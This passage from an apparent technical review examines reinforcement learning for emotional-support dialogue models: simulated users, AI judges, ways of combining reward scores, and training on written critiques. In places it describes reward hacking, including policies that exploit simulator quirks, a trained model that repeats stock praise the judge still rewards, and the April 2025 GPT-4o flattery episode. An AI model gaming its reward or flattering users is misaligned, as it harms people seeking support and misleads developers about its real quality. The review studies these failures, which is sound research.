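All of these experiments trained and tested policies with simulated users of the same design, so a policy could learn to score well with the simulator without becoming better at supporting people. Testing with a different language model behind the simulated user is a partial check. *RLVER* used DeepSeek-V3 for both training and testing by default. Yang and colleagues trained with a Qwen model and tested with GPT-4o, and *MICA* trained with Qwen3-235B and tested with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gains in those two studies can't come only from the quirks of one model, but the instructions and scoring scheme stayed largely the same.

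Zhu and colleagues trained models with Qwen3-Max as the simulated user, then tested them with both Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The 8B model gained 45 points when tested with Qwen3-Max and 40 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Qwen3-32B gained 25 points with Qwen3-Max but only 13 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its score of +28.7 with Qwen3-Max was higher than those of all 15 models on the leaderboard, but with DeepSeek-V4-Pro it scored +18.9, and seven of them did better. About half of the larger model's gain was apparently specific to Qwen3-Max.

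Each simulator model also ranked higher when it played the user. Qwen3-Max fell from third to eleventh when DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaced it as the simulated user, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from tenth to second. On the older SAGE test, which uses a different simulated user, both trained models gained about 12 points. Zhu and colleagues report these transfer results only for the full method, so we can't tell whether its advantage over training on the final score also transfers.

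### Do simulated users behave like real people?

Two simulators can agree and both be wrong about how people behave. *EMPA* cites earlier research on search assistants that found general-purpose language models to be overly cooperative when simulating users. A sample conversation from Yang and colleagues seems to show this. The simulated user, who has trouble sleeping and low self-esteem, welcomes the first suggestion, to set aside time each day for reflection, and feels hopeful one message later. The judge marks the problem as solved after ten messages, while conversations between people in ESConv averaged almost thirty.

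In *RLVER*, scores depended heavily on how cooperative the simulated user was. Wang and colleagues built a more reserved version of the user, which accepted 33% of the policy's strategies instead of 52% and revealed less about its feelings. The best model's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6 with this version. If real people are closer to the reserved user, the main result is too optimistic. Training with the reserved user didn't help. The resulting model scored only 44.7 with that user and 66.4 with the easier one. Wang and colleagues suggest that a reserved user gives a weak policy too little positive feedback to learn what works. The most realistic simulated user may therefore not be the best one to train with, at least at the start.

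EMPA tries to make its simulated user harder to please. Half of its test users are defensive, and its rubric penalises empathy that is only for show. To test the rubric, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues replaced 98 replies with platitudes, slogans or psychological jargon. The measured effect of the reply fell in 82% of cases, whereas an AI judge without the rubric scored the replacements higher than the originals on average. The rubric clearly helps against empty replies written by researchers, but reinforcement learning searches for weaknesses much more persistently than they did.

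*MICA*'s own sample conversation suggests that some remain. In it, a user is delighted to have finally learned to parallel park. Over twelve turns, the trained policy tells them three times, in nearly the same words, that they didn't suddenly become better or stronger, and twice that something matters more than any external success. The rubric calls for a heavy penalty for repeating a formula, yet the judge gave eleven of the twelve replies a net gain of 1 point on every need, and the other reply even more. This is a single conversation, but Zhang and colleagues chose it to illustrate what their method had learned.

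The strongest comparison with people comes from *EIBench*. Annotators played the user with two anonymous models in the same scenario and chose the one that handled it better. The human ranking of the 15 models, based on more than 4,000 such choices, correlated at 0.82 with the ranking from Qwen3-Max and 0.70 with the one from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Some models ranked very differently with people than with the simulators. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, came eighth and tenth with the simulators but second with people. Based on sample dialogues, Zhu and colleagues suggest that annotators liked Gemini's habit of putting itself on the user's side ("let's figure this out together") more than the simulators did.

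This is decent evidence that a simulated user can tell a good model from a bad one, but training requires it to tell better attempts from worse ones by the same model. The annotators were acting out a scenario, so their choices don't show whether someone in real distress would have felt better. They also compared only the 15 leaderboard models, not the ones trained on the simulator's rewards, which had the most opportunity to exploit its mistakes.

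Yang and colleagues did have three further annotators read 100 dialogues from a trained policy and decide whether the user's problem had been solved. The AI judge agreed with their majority verdict about as well as they agreed with each other (0.79 and 0.80 on a scale similar to κ). This supports the AI judge's reading of the transcripts, but it doesn't show whether the simulated user is realistic. If the simulated user calms down too easily, people and the AI judge will both read transcripts in which the problem is solved. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure changes in real users' emotional intensity.

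The GRPO and *MICA* models were trained and tested with the same kind of simulated user, so a flaw in that user can't easily explain why *MICA* did so much better. Turn-level credit made the policy better at improving the measured state. But whether that helps people depends on how good the measure is, and a more efficient algorithm will also exploit a faulty measure more efficiently. A direct test would randomly assign volunteers with everyday problems to the GRPO-trained or the *MICA*-trained model and ask them to rate their distress before and after, as the people in ESConv did.

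## Experiments with several qualities scored separately

The simulated users in *MICA* and *EIBench* produce several measurements after each reply, but both methods merge these into one number before training. Other researchers keep the scores for different qualities separate for longer, or combine them with rules that stop a good score from hiding a bad one. Their models usually improve, but developers who replace a single score with several often also introduce a better judge or new labels, and either change could explain the improvement.

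### Fine-grained feedback on single answers

An early comparison used single long answers instead of conversations. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained a small model, T5-large, to answer ambiguous factual questions from a set of supplied passages. Workers highlighted the words at fault in each answer and sorted the errors into three categories:

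- irrelevance, repetition or incoherence
- incorrect or unverifiable facts
- missing information

Two workers rarely highlighted exactly the same words, but they agreed on whether a clause was irrelevant or repetitive 83% of the time, on whether a sentence contained a factual error 92% of the time, and on whether an answer was incomplete 85% of the time. The researchers therefore scored irrelevance and repetition by clause, factual errors by sentence, and incompleteness by answer. In the full dataset, 75% of answers were labelled incomplete. If each worker used that label at the same rate, 85% agreement corresponds to a κ of 0.6, close to the clinicians' figure for the *DistressBench* checklists.

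The same workers also gave overall preferences by comparing every pair among four answers to a question. Each task took about six minutes and cost about $1.65 per question. Finch and colleagues had found detailed labels more than five times as expensive as overall ratings, but their overall ratings were quick scores from 1 to 5, whereas comparing four long answers takes time.

A separate reward model learned to predict each category, and PPO trained the policy on a weighted sum:

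r_t = 0.3 × relevance + 0.5 × factuality + 0.3 × completeness

Each reward term applies only at the last token of the clause, sentence or answer it scores. Relevance and factuality are scored +1 or −1 and weighted 0.3 and 0.5, so a one-clause sentence that is on topic but false earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 at its last token, regardless of the rest of the answer. A further term penalises drift from the initial model.

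The comparison policy was trained with a single reward model fitted to overall preferences. The policy with three rewards made fewer errors in every category, and workers found its answers more complete in 39 of 200 comparisons and less complete in 19. But their overall preference was much weaker. They preferred the three-reward policy 61 times and the single-reward policy 49 times, with 90 ties, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

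The single-score reward model was also inaccurate. It predicted which of two answers workers preferred only 57.2% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. The completeness model reached 70.9% on its own pairs. Wu and colleagues think this suggests that overall judgements of long answers are ambiguous. If they are right, specific questions helped by producing cleaner labels, which made the reward models more accurate. The experiment can't show whether keeping the three scores separate had any further benefit.

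Their other experiment separates these causes better, but it tests the timing of rewards rather than separate qualities. GPT-2 had to continue web text without producing toxic language, and one toxicity classifier supplied both kinds of reward. It either scored the finished text or measured how much each new sentence changed the score. The most toxic of four continuations had an average toxicity of 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training on the single score, and 0.081 after training on the changes. Both versions used the same classifier, so the extra gain came from credit assignment, as in *MICA*.

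The three rewards for question answering also conflicted. When the researchers removed the relevance reward, answers grew 76% longer, because the model copied large parts of the passages, and the completeness score rose from 0.27 to 0.74. Doubling the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 made answers about a third shorter, but the share of sentences that the reward model classified as factual fell from 86% to 76%. Separate scores don't remove this trade-off, but they let a developer see it and choose how to balance the qualities.

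### Emotional support and coherence in one reward

In the same year, Zhou and colleagues applied a similar mixture of rewards to emotional support with a model called SUPPORTER. One reward compared a reply's tone with that of the user's next message, and another went to replies that were more positive than the message they answered. The other two came from classifiers that checked whether the reply fitted the conversation before it and the user's message after it. The total was a weighted sum of the four rewards, with each weight set to 0.1 or 1.0 after a search.

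Positive tone needs to be balanced against other qualities, such as coherence. MoEL, an older model, scored well on tone partly by repeating stock phrases such as "I am glad I could help you", but its coherence score was only 0.39, compared with 0.68 for SUPPORTER.

In SUPPORTER, the support rewards and the coherence rewards seemed to help each other. Removing the two support rewards lowered the tone score from 0.743 to 0.664 and coherence with the earlier conversation from 0.681 to 0.660. Removing the two coherence rewards instead lowered them to 0.707 and 0.652. Both scores were also training rewards, so the drops show that the model learned what it was trained on, but not that people would notice the difference.

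Crowdworkers who chatted with the models about 100 situations preferred SUPPORTER to a BlenderBot model trained on ESConv, by 56.5% to 30.4%. They also found it more coherent, by 53.8% to 31.8%, although the coherence classifier had scored BlenderBot slightly higher. But SUPPORTER had a new architecture as well as new rewards, and people never compared models that differed only in their rewards.

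A more detailed reward also creates more opportunities for design errors. Zhou and colleagues wanted replies to start mostly empathetic and become more encouraging. The published formula multiplies a reply's extra positivity at turn t by cos(π/2 × t/10), which is 0.99 at turn 1 and 0.16 at turn 9. It therefore rewards positivity most at the start of the conversation, when the user is least likely to want it.

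### Four ways to combine scores

Suppose the user whose presentation went badly has just mentioned that their manager took over. In reply X, the model recognises exactly how humiliating that was, then tells the user to send the manager an angry email tonight. In reply Y, the model is vaguer about the feeling but asks what that moment was like. The table gives made-up scores from 0 to 1 for the five qualities in *FACES*. "Visual" means reading the user's face and posture correctly, and "outcome" means the quality of the final reply.

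| Reply | Visual | Emotion | Situation | Strategy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (angry email) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Y (open question) | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Four common aggregation rules turn these scores into the following rewards.

| Rule | Calculation | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Average of the five, with equal weights | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Geometric mean | Fifth root of the product of the five | 0.54 | 0.66 |
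| Worst dimension (Tchebycheff) | Lowest of the five | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Gating | Average of the first three × strategy × outcome | 0.05 | 0.26 |

Reply X scores higher than Y under the sum but lower under the other three rules. If X and Y were the only replies in a GRPO group, X would get an advantage of +1 under the sum and −1 under any of the others, so switching from the sum to another rule would reverse the direction of training.

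Under a weighted sum, a tenth of a point on strategy adds the same amount to the reward whatever the other scores are. Changing the weights only changes how much of one score makes up for a loss in another. Counting strategy double would put Y ahead in this example, but a slightly better outcome score could still make up for terrible advice. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 may have gone wrong in a similar way, when a new signal for user approval offset the signals that had restrained flattery.

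Under gating, raising X's strategy score from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles its reward, whereas the average rises by only 0.02. This focuses training on the worst fault. But if a judge gives a reply 0 for strategy, the reward is 0 however well the reply understood the user, so the policy learns nothing from differences in understanding. A single mistaken zero can also remove a good reply's entire reward. The worst-dimension rule is even narrower, since it ignores every score except the lowest.

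Gating is a compromise that lets the three kinds of understanding partly make up for each other and treats only strategy and outcome as indispensable. The visual score in *FACES*, for reading the user's face, is either 0 or 1, so the geometric mean and the worst-dimension rule would give zero to any reply that failed on it, however well the reply scored on understanding the user's words.

### FACES: a score for each part of the output

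*FACES*, from October 2026, uses gating to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads a conversation together with images of the user. The policy writes its output in marked stages. It describes what it sees, names the emotion, explains the situation, picks a strategy and then replies. An image-matching model checks the description, and a text-similarity model compares the named emotion with a reference. An AI judge grades the situation, strategy and reply against reference versions from 1 to 5, and the method rescales these grades to run from 0 to 1. The total reward is

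R = (visual + emotion + situation) / 3 × strategy × outcome

or zero if the output doesn't follow the format.

This total has a smaller role in training than the formula suggests. For each quality, the algorithm ranks the four outputs in a group and converts the ranks into advantages of +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. It then multiplies every positive advantage by

g = 0.1 + 0.9 × R / (highest R in the group)

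and leaves negative ones unchanged. Finally, it applies each advantage to the stage of the output that the score concerns, with full weight on the last five tokens of the stage and 80% on the earlier ones.

Suppose X has the best situation score in its group and the worst strategy score, and Y has the highest total. For X, g = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.048/0.264, or about 0.26. Its account of the situation gets an advantage of about +0.40 instead of +1.5, while its choice of strategy gets the full −1.5. Training therefore mildly encourages the policy to understand the user and strongly discourages it from recommending the email, whereas a single score would have encouraged both or discouraged both.

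An AI judge rated replies from *FACES* 4.04 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.61 for FIRES, an earlier method. Most of the gain was in empathy, which rose from 3.06 to 3.98. Three annotators compared replies to 450 test conversations and preferred *FACES* in 75.3% of cases and FIRES in 14.0%. They saw only the first 15 words of each reply, to remove any advantage from length. This limit makes the comparison with FIRES more convincing but weakens the one with GPT-4o, which *FACES* won by 76.0% to 14.0%. GPT-4o was not trained on this dataset of short replies, and the first 15 words of its replies may leave out the main point.

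### Better scores or separate scores?

FIRES trained mainly on how closely a reply's wording and level of empathy matched those of a reference. *FACES* replaced these measures with an AI judge that considers meaning, so the gain from 3.61 to 4.04 reflects both a better judge and separate scores. It also had extra supervision, because its rewards used references for the emotion, situation and strategy as targets. Partial versions give some idea of what each change contributed. The table shows how far the replies' measured empathy was from that of the reference replies, where lower is better.

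| Version | Distance from reference |
|---|---|
| Rewards for format and outcome only | 0.441 |
| Full method without routing scores to stages | 0.490 |
| Full method without the new scorers | 0.419 |
| Full method without gating | 0.406 |
| Full method | 0.364 |

Routing seems to matter most. Without it, the method did worse than training on the outcome score alone, although it did slightly better on another measure of similarity to the references. The full method's lead over outcome-only training is harder to interpret because the full method may also have had more training. *FACES* uses the same format and outcome rewards in a warm-up stage and then trains for three more epochs, and the outcome-only model may just be the result of that warm-up.

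Gating had a smaller effect. Setting g to 1 throughout, so that the total reward no longer scales the advantages, lowered the AI judge's average score on the validation set from 4.01 to 3.86. Human evaluators did not rate any of the partial versions.

The two judges also seem to measure different things. After training, the judge that supplied the rewards still gave the policy an average of 0.17 for strategy and 0.16 for outcome on a sample of 100 conversations. These are about 1.7 and 1.6 on its original scale, between "poor" and "weak". The evaluation judge, which scored replies without the references, gave them about 4 out of 5. A sensible reply whose strategy differs from the reference probably loses points with the training judge but not with the evaluation judge, in which case the strategy score partly penalises originality.

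Training with the better feedback also took 2.45 times as many GPU hours as training with FIRES's rewards. *FACES* trains and tests on single replies to recorded conversations, so the strategy score can't reflect how a choice of strategy affects later turns.

### How often does a sum reward a bad reply?

The case for gating assumes that sums often reward replies like X. *FACES* tested this on 1,829 outputs sampled for 369 conversations. For each aggregation rule, it took the 457 outputs with the highest rewards, a quarter of the sample, and counted the critical failures, defined as outputs whose strategy or outcome score was in the bottom quarter of the whole sample. Critical failures made up 2.4% of the top outputs under the linear rule, which is a plain average, and none under the geometric mean, the worst-dimension rule or gating.

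The difference is 11 outputs out of 457. It is also partly guaranteed by definition, because a rule that multiplies by strategy and outcome can hardly give a top reward to an output that scores badly on either. On three measures that don't depend on the AI judge, the 11 outputs scored between 3% and 9% lower than the average output that gating picked. This suggests they were somewhat worse, but "critical failure" is a strong term for a gap of that size.

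GRPO compares outputs for the same conversation with each other, and within these groups the two rules differed even less. A critical failure received the highest reward in 14.9% of groups under the linear rule (about 55 groups) and 11.1% under gating (about 41). Gating can't help when every output in a group is poor, because GRPO still reinforces the least bad one.

The check gives no reason to prefer gating to the simpler geometric mean, which also avoided all the failures. The outputs picked by gating had a slightly higher average strategy score (0.343, compared with 0.313 for the geometric mean), but gating gives strategy extra influence by design. The developers also didn't train a policy with each rule. Training pushes a policy toward outputs that its reward overrates, so 11 cases in a fixed sample could become many more over thousands of updates. That would be the strongest reason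 to avoid a plain sum, but this check doesn't test it.

### Labels for the steps before a reply

*FACES* uses references and AI judges to assess each stage. *PEER* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses human labels instead. Its model analyses the conversation history, infers the user's emotional state and selects a strategy before it replies. Annotators marked each of these steps true or false in 5,467 dialogues and chose between two replies in each. They agreed more on the steps (κ = 0.69) than on the replies (κ = 0.56), which fits the earlier finding that specific questions get more consistent answers.

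The reward model was trained on these labels, and the policy earned 0.5 points for each correct step, 0.5 for a reply at least as good as the reference, and 1 for following the format. Because the points are simply added, the steps can outweigh the reply. An output with three correct steps and a bad reply earns 1.5 points for content, while one with a good reply and only one correct step earns 1.0. The reward model was also better at recognising good steps than bad ones. It identified 67% of the wrong analyses of the history but only 30% of the wrong emotional inferences.

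The table gives results on two tests with simulated users: ESC-Eval, in which AI judges score five-turn conversations, and SAGE, the emotion test that *RLVER* used.

| Model | ESC-Eval | SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, ordinary prompt | 84.2 | 72.5 |
| After imitation training | 74.0 | 26.0 |
| After reinforcement learning on steps and replies | 86.6 | 73.5 |
| With a penalty for repetition as well | 88.9 | 85.1 |

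The imitation-trained model was much worse than the original, which makes reinforcement learning look very effective by comparison. The model trained on steps and replies scored 2.4 points higher than the original on ESC-Eval and 1 point higher on SAGE. Wang and colleagues didn't train a version on replies alone, so the step labels may not have contributed even to this smaller gain.

Penalising repetition made a larger difference on SAGE. The penalty divides an output's reward by a factor that grows with its similarity to the conversation history, and by another that grows with its similarity to the other outputs in the group. For an output of normal length with a similarity of 0.5 on both counts, a reward of 2.5 points falls to about 1.1. Variety is thus another separately scored quality, combined by division instead of addition, and scoring it needed no human labels.

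### Rewarding a change of tactics

Repetition is also a quality that a judge of single replies can't assess. A reply that validates the user's feelings and offers advice may be excellent at turn 2 but tiresome by turn 5. In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) measured repetition across ten tactics, such as validation, questioning, paraphrasing and advice. They trained a classifier to label each sentence, then calculated how often a tactic in one reply reappeared in the next. The rate was 0.50 to 0.56 for three older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2) and 0.27 for human supporters.

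Longer replies contain more tactics, which accounts for some of the difference. But people used a tactic about as often whether or not the previous reply had used it, while the models used it much less often when the previous reply had not. The models therefore do seem to get stuck on the same tactics. In conversations where the model repeated more tactics, users were somewhat less willing to talk to it again (correlation −0.29).

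Their training method, MINT, adds a novelty reward to an existing reward model for counselling quality. The novelty reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, between the mix of tactics in the new reply (Q) and in the previous one (P):

novelty = sum over tactics of Q(k) × log( Q(k) / P(k) )

The method first adds 0.1 to every tactic's count to avoid dividing by zero, and it caps the novelty score at 5. If the previous reply had two sentences of validation and two of advice, another reply with the same mix has a novelty of 0. Keeping the validation but replacing the advice with two questions gives about 1.2, and replacing both tactics gives about 2.4. GRPO then samples eight replies to the same recorded history, scales quality and novelty to between 0 and 1 within the group, and trains on their sum.

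The table shows results for Qwen3-4B. The empathy score, from 1 to 5, is the average of an AI judge's scores for six qualities. The last column shows the repetition expected if tactics were chosen at random and all ten were equally common, calculated from the average number of tactics per reply.

| Replies | Empathy | Tactics per reply | Repetition | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 2.90 | 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
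| Untrained model | 3.75 | 4.7 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Quality reward only | 4.62 | 6.6 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Quality and novelty | 4.67 | 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Quality and breadth | 3.49 | 8.8 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Almost all of the gain in empathy came from the quality reward. The novelty reward added 0.05 points to a gain of 0.87, and with a 1.7-billion-parameter model it added 0.12 to a gain of 0.82. But it reduced repetition as intended, from 0.67 to 0.42, slightly below the rate expected by chance. Training on quality alone had increased repetition, mostly because the model fitted more tactics into each reply.

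Both versions used the same quality reward and starting model, so the change came from the added signal, not a better judge. This is the cleanest such comparison among the emotional support experiments, although training still uses a plain sum of the two scores.

Average empathy changed only slightly, but some of the individual scores changed more. With the novelty reward, unsolicited advice fell from 1.73 to 1.11 (lower is better) and understanding rose from 4.05 to 4.30, but validation fell from 4.58 to 4.11. The study didn't ask people whether they preferred the result, which would depend on how much they value validation.

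Adding another score can also do harm. When Zhan and colleagues rewarded breadth, the use of many tactics within one reply, the model put nearly all ten tactics into every reply. Some of those tactics involve talking about oneself, and the judge's score for self-centredness rose from 1.05 to 4.23 out of 5. Breadth was easy to measure and sounded desirable, but rewarding it directly overwhelmed the quality score.

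Prompting alone achieved part of the result. When the researchers told the untrained 4B model which tactics earlier replies had used and asked for different ones, repetition fell to 0.40, but empathy barely improved. In all these tests, the models continued recorded conversations between people, so the context never included their own earlier replies. Testing in live conversations would show whether a model trained for novelty keeps adapting to the user or alternates between two sets of tactics.

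### Meaning, sound and emotion in speech

Spoken dialogue offers a sharper test of whether one quality can stand in for another, because a sensible reply can sound terrible. Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, avoided an aggregation rule for scores altogether. They built a separate set of preference pairs for each quality, using replies to recorded telephone conversations:

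- meaning: 51,100 pairs, based on an AI judge's scores for coherence and relevance
- sound quality: 32,000 pairs, based on an automatic estimate of how natural the speech sounds
- intelligibility: 61,000 pairs, based on how accurately a speech recogniser could transcribe the reply
- emotion: 21,600 pairs, based on similarity to the emotion in the real speaker's voice

They trained on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the better reply in each pair more probable relative to the worse one, without a reward model. For the last three qualities, both replies in a pair have the same words, so a difference in wording can't be mistaken for better sound. This is a simple way to make each score measure only the intended quality, but it would be much harder to do for empathy and strategy, which both depend on the words.

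Arora and colleagues report that training on one quality improved mainly that quality, while training on all of them improved both meaning and naturalness. In *Sotopia-RL*, by contrast, rewarding only the relationship raised the goal score as much as rewarding the goal did. Separate feedback can add more when the qualities are distinct, like wording and sound, than when they overlap.

A model trained only on meaning receives no information about sound, so joint training helps partly by providing more supervision. The study had no single-score baseline that combined all four measurements into one preference per pair of replies. Such a baseline would have shown whether keeping the measurements separate mattered. Even without an explicit weighting rule, the number of usable pairs helps determine how much each quality counts if training draws pairs in proportion to the size of each set. Intelligibility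 would then supply 37% of the comparisons and emotion only 13%.

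## Training on written critiques as well as scores

A score of 4 can mean that a reply gave advice too early or that it dismissed the user's feelings. *Listening to the Echo* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to argue for training on written critiques as well as scores. It argues that a low score doesn't show the policy what to write instead, and that fixed rubrics reward stock phrases such as "I'm sorry to hear that", which look empathetic to a judge but can leave the user unmoved. Its method, RAPO (Reaction Aware Policy Optimization), scores replies by a simulated user's reactions and also trains on a written critique of the worst reply.

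GRPO compares the scores of several sampled replies, so scores alone can move the policy toward a better reply if the group contains one. But if all four sampled replies offer tips, no set of scores can teach the policy to ask a question, whereas a written critique can describe a reply that the policy never sampled.

### From reactions to a ranking

RAPO starts with about 13,000 supporter turns from ESConv, and GPT-4o keeps the 5,412 it judges pivotal. Ye, Zhao and colleagues describe these as turns that change the user's emotional course. The published prompt uses a looser criterion, whether the reply contains a support skill worth learning, and excludes greetings and empty acknowledgements.

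For each of these turns, the policy samples four candidates, each with a strategy and a reply. A simulated user then responds to each one. DeepSeek-R1 reads all four replies and reactions together, judges them from the user's point of view, and gives each reply a rank, a score between 0 and 1, and a critique.

The idea of judging the replies together comes from work on role-play. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *CPO* that a judge scoring replies one at a time may give the same reply 0.8 now and 0.7 or 0.9 later. GRPO magnifies this noise because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In their method, Comparative Policy Optimization (CPO), the judge scores the whole group at once. In a test with 50 dialogue contexts and five replies to each, group scoring raised the correlation with human scores by 15% to 25%, depending on the judge.

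The gains from training were smaller. On the role-play test CharacterBench, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.33 after imitation training, 3.41 with GRPO added and 3.49 with CPO added instead. On a second test, CharacterEval, the scores were 3.29, 3.30 and 3.36, but the two other trained models scored the same with CPO as after imitation training alone. Human evaluators also preferred CPO, though less clearly than the AI judge did, and their agreement was moderate (κ = 0.47).

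Joint scoring should make the ranking of replies more reliable, but it doesn't stop GRPO from magnifying trivial differences between them. RAPO's judge must give four replies different scores even when they are equally good.

### Imitating the policy that has read the critique

RAPO uses the scores in GRPO as usual and the critique for self-distillation, a technique it takes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026). Ordinary distillation trains a model to imitate a stronger teacher model, while in self-distillation the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt.

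RAPO takes the lowest-scoring reply in the group and gives the policy the critique and the simulated user's reaction. The policy then calculates how probable each word of that reply is given the critique, so it doesn't need to write a new reply. Training moves the probabilities it assigns without the critique towards those values.

Suppose the user writes that they lost their thread during the presentation, and the worst reply begins "Try rehearsing aloud". The critique is that the user hadn't asked for advice and seemed to have more to tell. The table gives made-up probabilities for a reply's first word.

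| First word | Before the critique | After the critique | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try | 0.60 | 0.10 | −1.79 |
| What | 0.20 | 0.70 | +1.25 |
| Anything else | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

The log ratio works like an advantage for each possible word. GRPO would also make "Try" less likely, but the score would not favour "What" over the other alternatives. Later words probably get a weaker correction, because once a reply has started with "Try rehearsing", even a policy given the critique is likely to continue with "aloud".

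If p is a word's probability before the critique and q its probability after it, the loss at each position is the sum of p × log(p/q) over the possible words, or about 0.82 here. Adding this up over the reply gives L_SD, and the combined objective is

J = J_GRPO − η × L_SD

where J_GRPO is the usual GRPO objective and η sets the weight of the critique. Ye, Zhao and colleagues derive that each word's advantage is then roughly its GRPO advantage plus η times the log ratio. They set η to 0.001. If the four replies score 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the worst has a GRPO advantage of −1.6036, and the critique changes the advantage of "Try" to −1.6054. The effective weight also depends on how the software averages the two losses over words and replies, so it may be larger than this. Still, the critique looks like a light correction to training that mostly follows the scores.

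The trained model does not need critiques when it talks to users. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), which proposes a similar method, calls this "compiling away" the need for feedback.

The best evidence for self-distillation comes from programming, where the feedback consists of error messages and failed tests. Hübotter and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-8B to 48.8% accuracy on a set of competition problems, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. When they averaged the word-by-word advantages into a single number per answer, the method did worse but still beat GRPO. Written feedback therefore helped partly by adding information and partly by showing where in the answer the mistake was.

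How far this carries over to dialogue is uncertain. The method relies on the model's ability to learn from feedback in its prompt, and with a 1.5-billion-parameter model it did worse than GRPO. Mixing it with GRPO, as RAPO does, helped a very small model but slightly hurt Qwen3-8B. Also, a critique of a consoling remark is a judge's opinion, unlike an error message, which is a fact about the program. Hübotter and colleagues left the method's use on open-ended text as an open question, which RAPO begins to answer.

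### What the critiques added

In the main test, EmoHarbor, GPT-4o plays 100 users with detailed profiles and rates ten qualities from 1 to 5. ESC-Eval also uses simulated conversations, but a specialised scoring model rates them from 0 to 4. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. Its two middle columns split EmoHarbor's average, using the published scores for each quality.

| Version | EmoHarbor | Human-likeness and safety | Other eight qualities | ESC-Eval |
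|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.10 | 3.25 | 1.81 | 1.27 |
| Neither reactions nor critiques | 2.15 | 3.28 | 1.87 | 1.99 |
| Critiques, no simulated reactions | 2.18 | 3.24 | 1.92 | 2.00 |
| Simulated reactions, no critiques | 2.22 | 3.32 | 1.95 | 2.00 |
| Full RAPO | 2.27 | 3.66 | 1.93 | 2.00 |

CPO with a fixed rubric uses neither simulated reactions nor critiques. Adding reactions raises its EmoHarbor score by 0.07, adding critiques raises it by 0.03, and adding both raises it by 0.12. The last two rows isolate the effect of critiques best, because both versions use scores based on simulated reactions. They differ by 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5. If scores vary between users with a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two averages of 100 users each has a standard error of about 0.07. Comparing the versions user by user could reduce that error, but a gap this small would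 still be weak evidence.

The gain in the average came from human-likeness, which rose from 2.61 to 2.90 with critiques, and safety, which rose from 4.02 to 4.42. The other eight qualities, which include solving the user's problem and adapting the strategy, were slightly lower on average with critiques than without them. Mood improvement scored 1.26 with critiques, 1.24 without them and 1.21 before any training. The critiques may have made the model sound more human and behave more safely, but there is little sign that they made users feel better.

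The clear improvements in problem resolution and mood that Ye, Zhao and colleagues credit to RAPO are gains over their GRPO baseline, which had dropped to 2.02 overall, below the untrained model. Compared with the untrained model, RAPO raised the overall score from 2.59 to 2.67 with Qwen3-8B and from 2.99 to 3.04 with Llama-3-8B. CPO scored 3.03 with Llama.

ESC-Eval can't show whether adding written critiques helps. Training raised the score from 1.27 to about 2, but the version without reactions or critiques achieved nearly all of that gain. Very different models also get the same score. For example, Llama-3-8B scored 2.00 after imitation training, even though its EmoHarbor score had fallen to 1.66.

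Much of the benefit in the ablation could also come from a better example reply. According to the published prompt for emotional support, the teacher sees this example along with the original reply, the critique and the reaction. When Hübotter and colleagues varied the teacher's information in programming, accuracy was 39.9% with error output alone, 42.6% with one of the model's own correct solutions alone, and 48.3% with both. Adding the original attempt to both lowered accuracy to 44.5%, because the teacher then stuck too closely to what the model had already written. Testing a version of RAPO whose teacher sees the better reply but no critique would show what the critique contributes.

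The Sotopia experiments, on social role-play, avoid this problem because the teacher's prompt contains no better reply. Adding critiques to simulated reactions raised the average goal score from 8.08 to 8.41 out of 10 when the model played both characters, and from 6.34 to 6.94 on the hard scenarios with GPT-4o as the partner. But the version with neither reactions nor critiques scored 6.74 on those hard scenarios. It seems more likely that these scores vary by several tenths of a point by chance than that reactions do harm without critiques, since reactions alone didn't lower scores nearly as much in the other settings.

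### Fifty dialogues per task

Annotators also compared RAPO's replies with those of the reduced versions. For each task, they read 50 dialogue contexts, each with two candidate replies, without knowing which model wrote which. Three master's students judged each pair, and the majority vote decided the result. Their agreement was moderate (κ = 0.52).

If w is the share of wins and l the share of losses, RAPO's lead is w − l, and its standard error is

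√( (w + l − (w − l)²) / 50 )

RAPO won 40% of the emotional support comparisons against the version without critiques, tied 38% and lost 22%. The lead is 18 points with a standard error of about 11, so the 95% interval runs from −3 to 39. The table lists the counts and intervals for all comparisons.

| RAPO against | Task | Wins | Ties | Losses | Lead in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
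| No critiques | Emotional support | 20 | 19 | 11 | 18 (−3 to 39) |
| No critiques | Sotopia | 20 | 17 | 13 | 14 (−8 to 36) |
| No reactions | Emotional support | 23 | 11 | 16 | 14 (−10 to 38) |
| No reactions | Sotopia | 22 | 12 | 16 | 12 (−12 to 36) |
| CPO | Emotional support | 21 | 17 | 12 | 18 (−4 to 40) |
| CPO | Sotopia | 23 | 13 | 14 | 18 (−5 to 41) |

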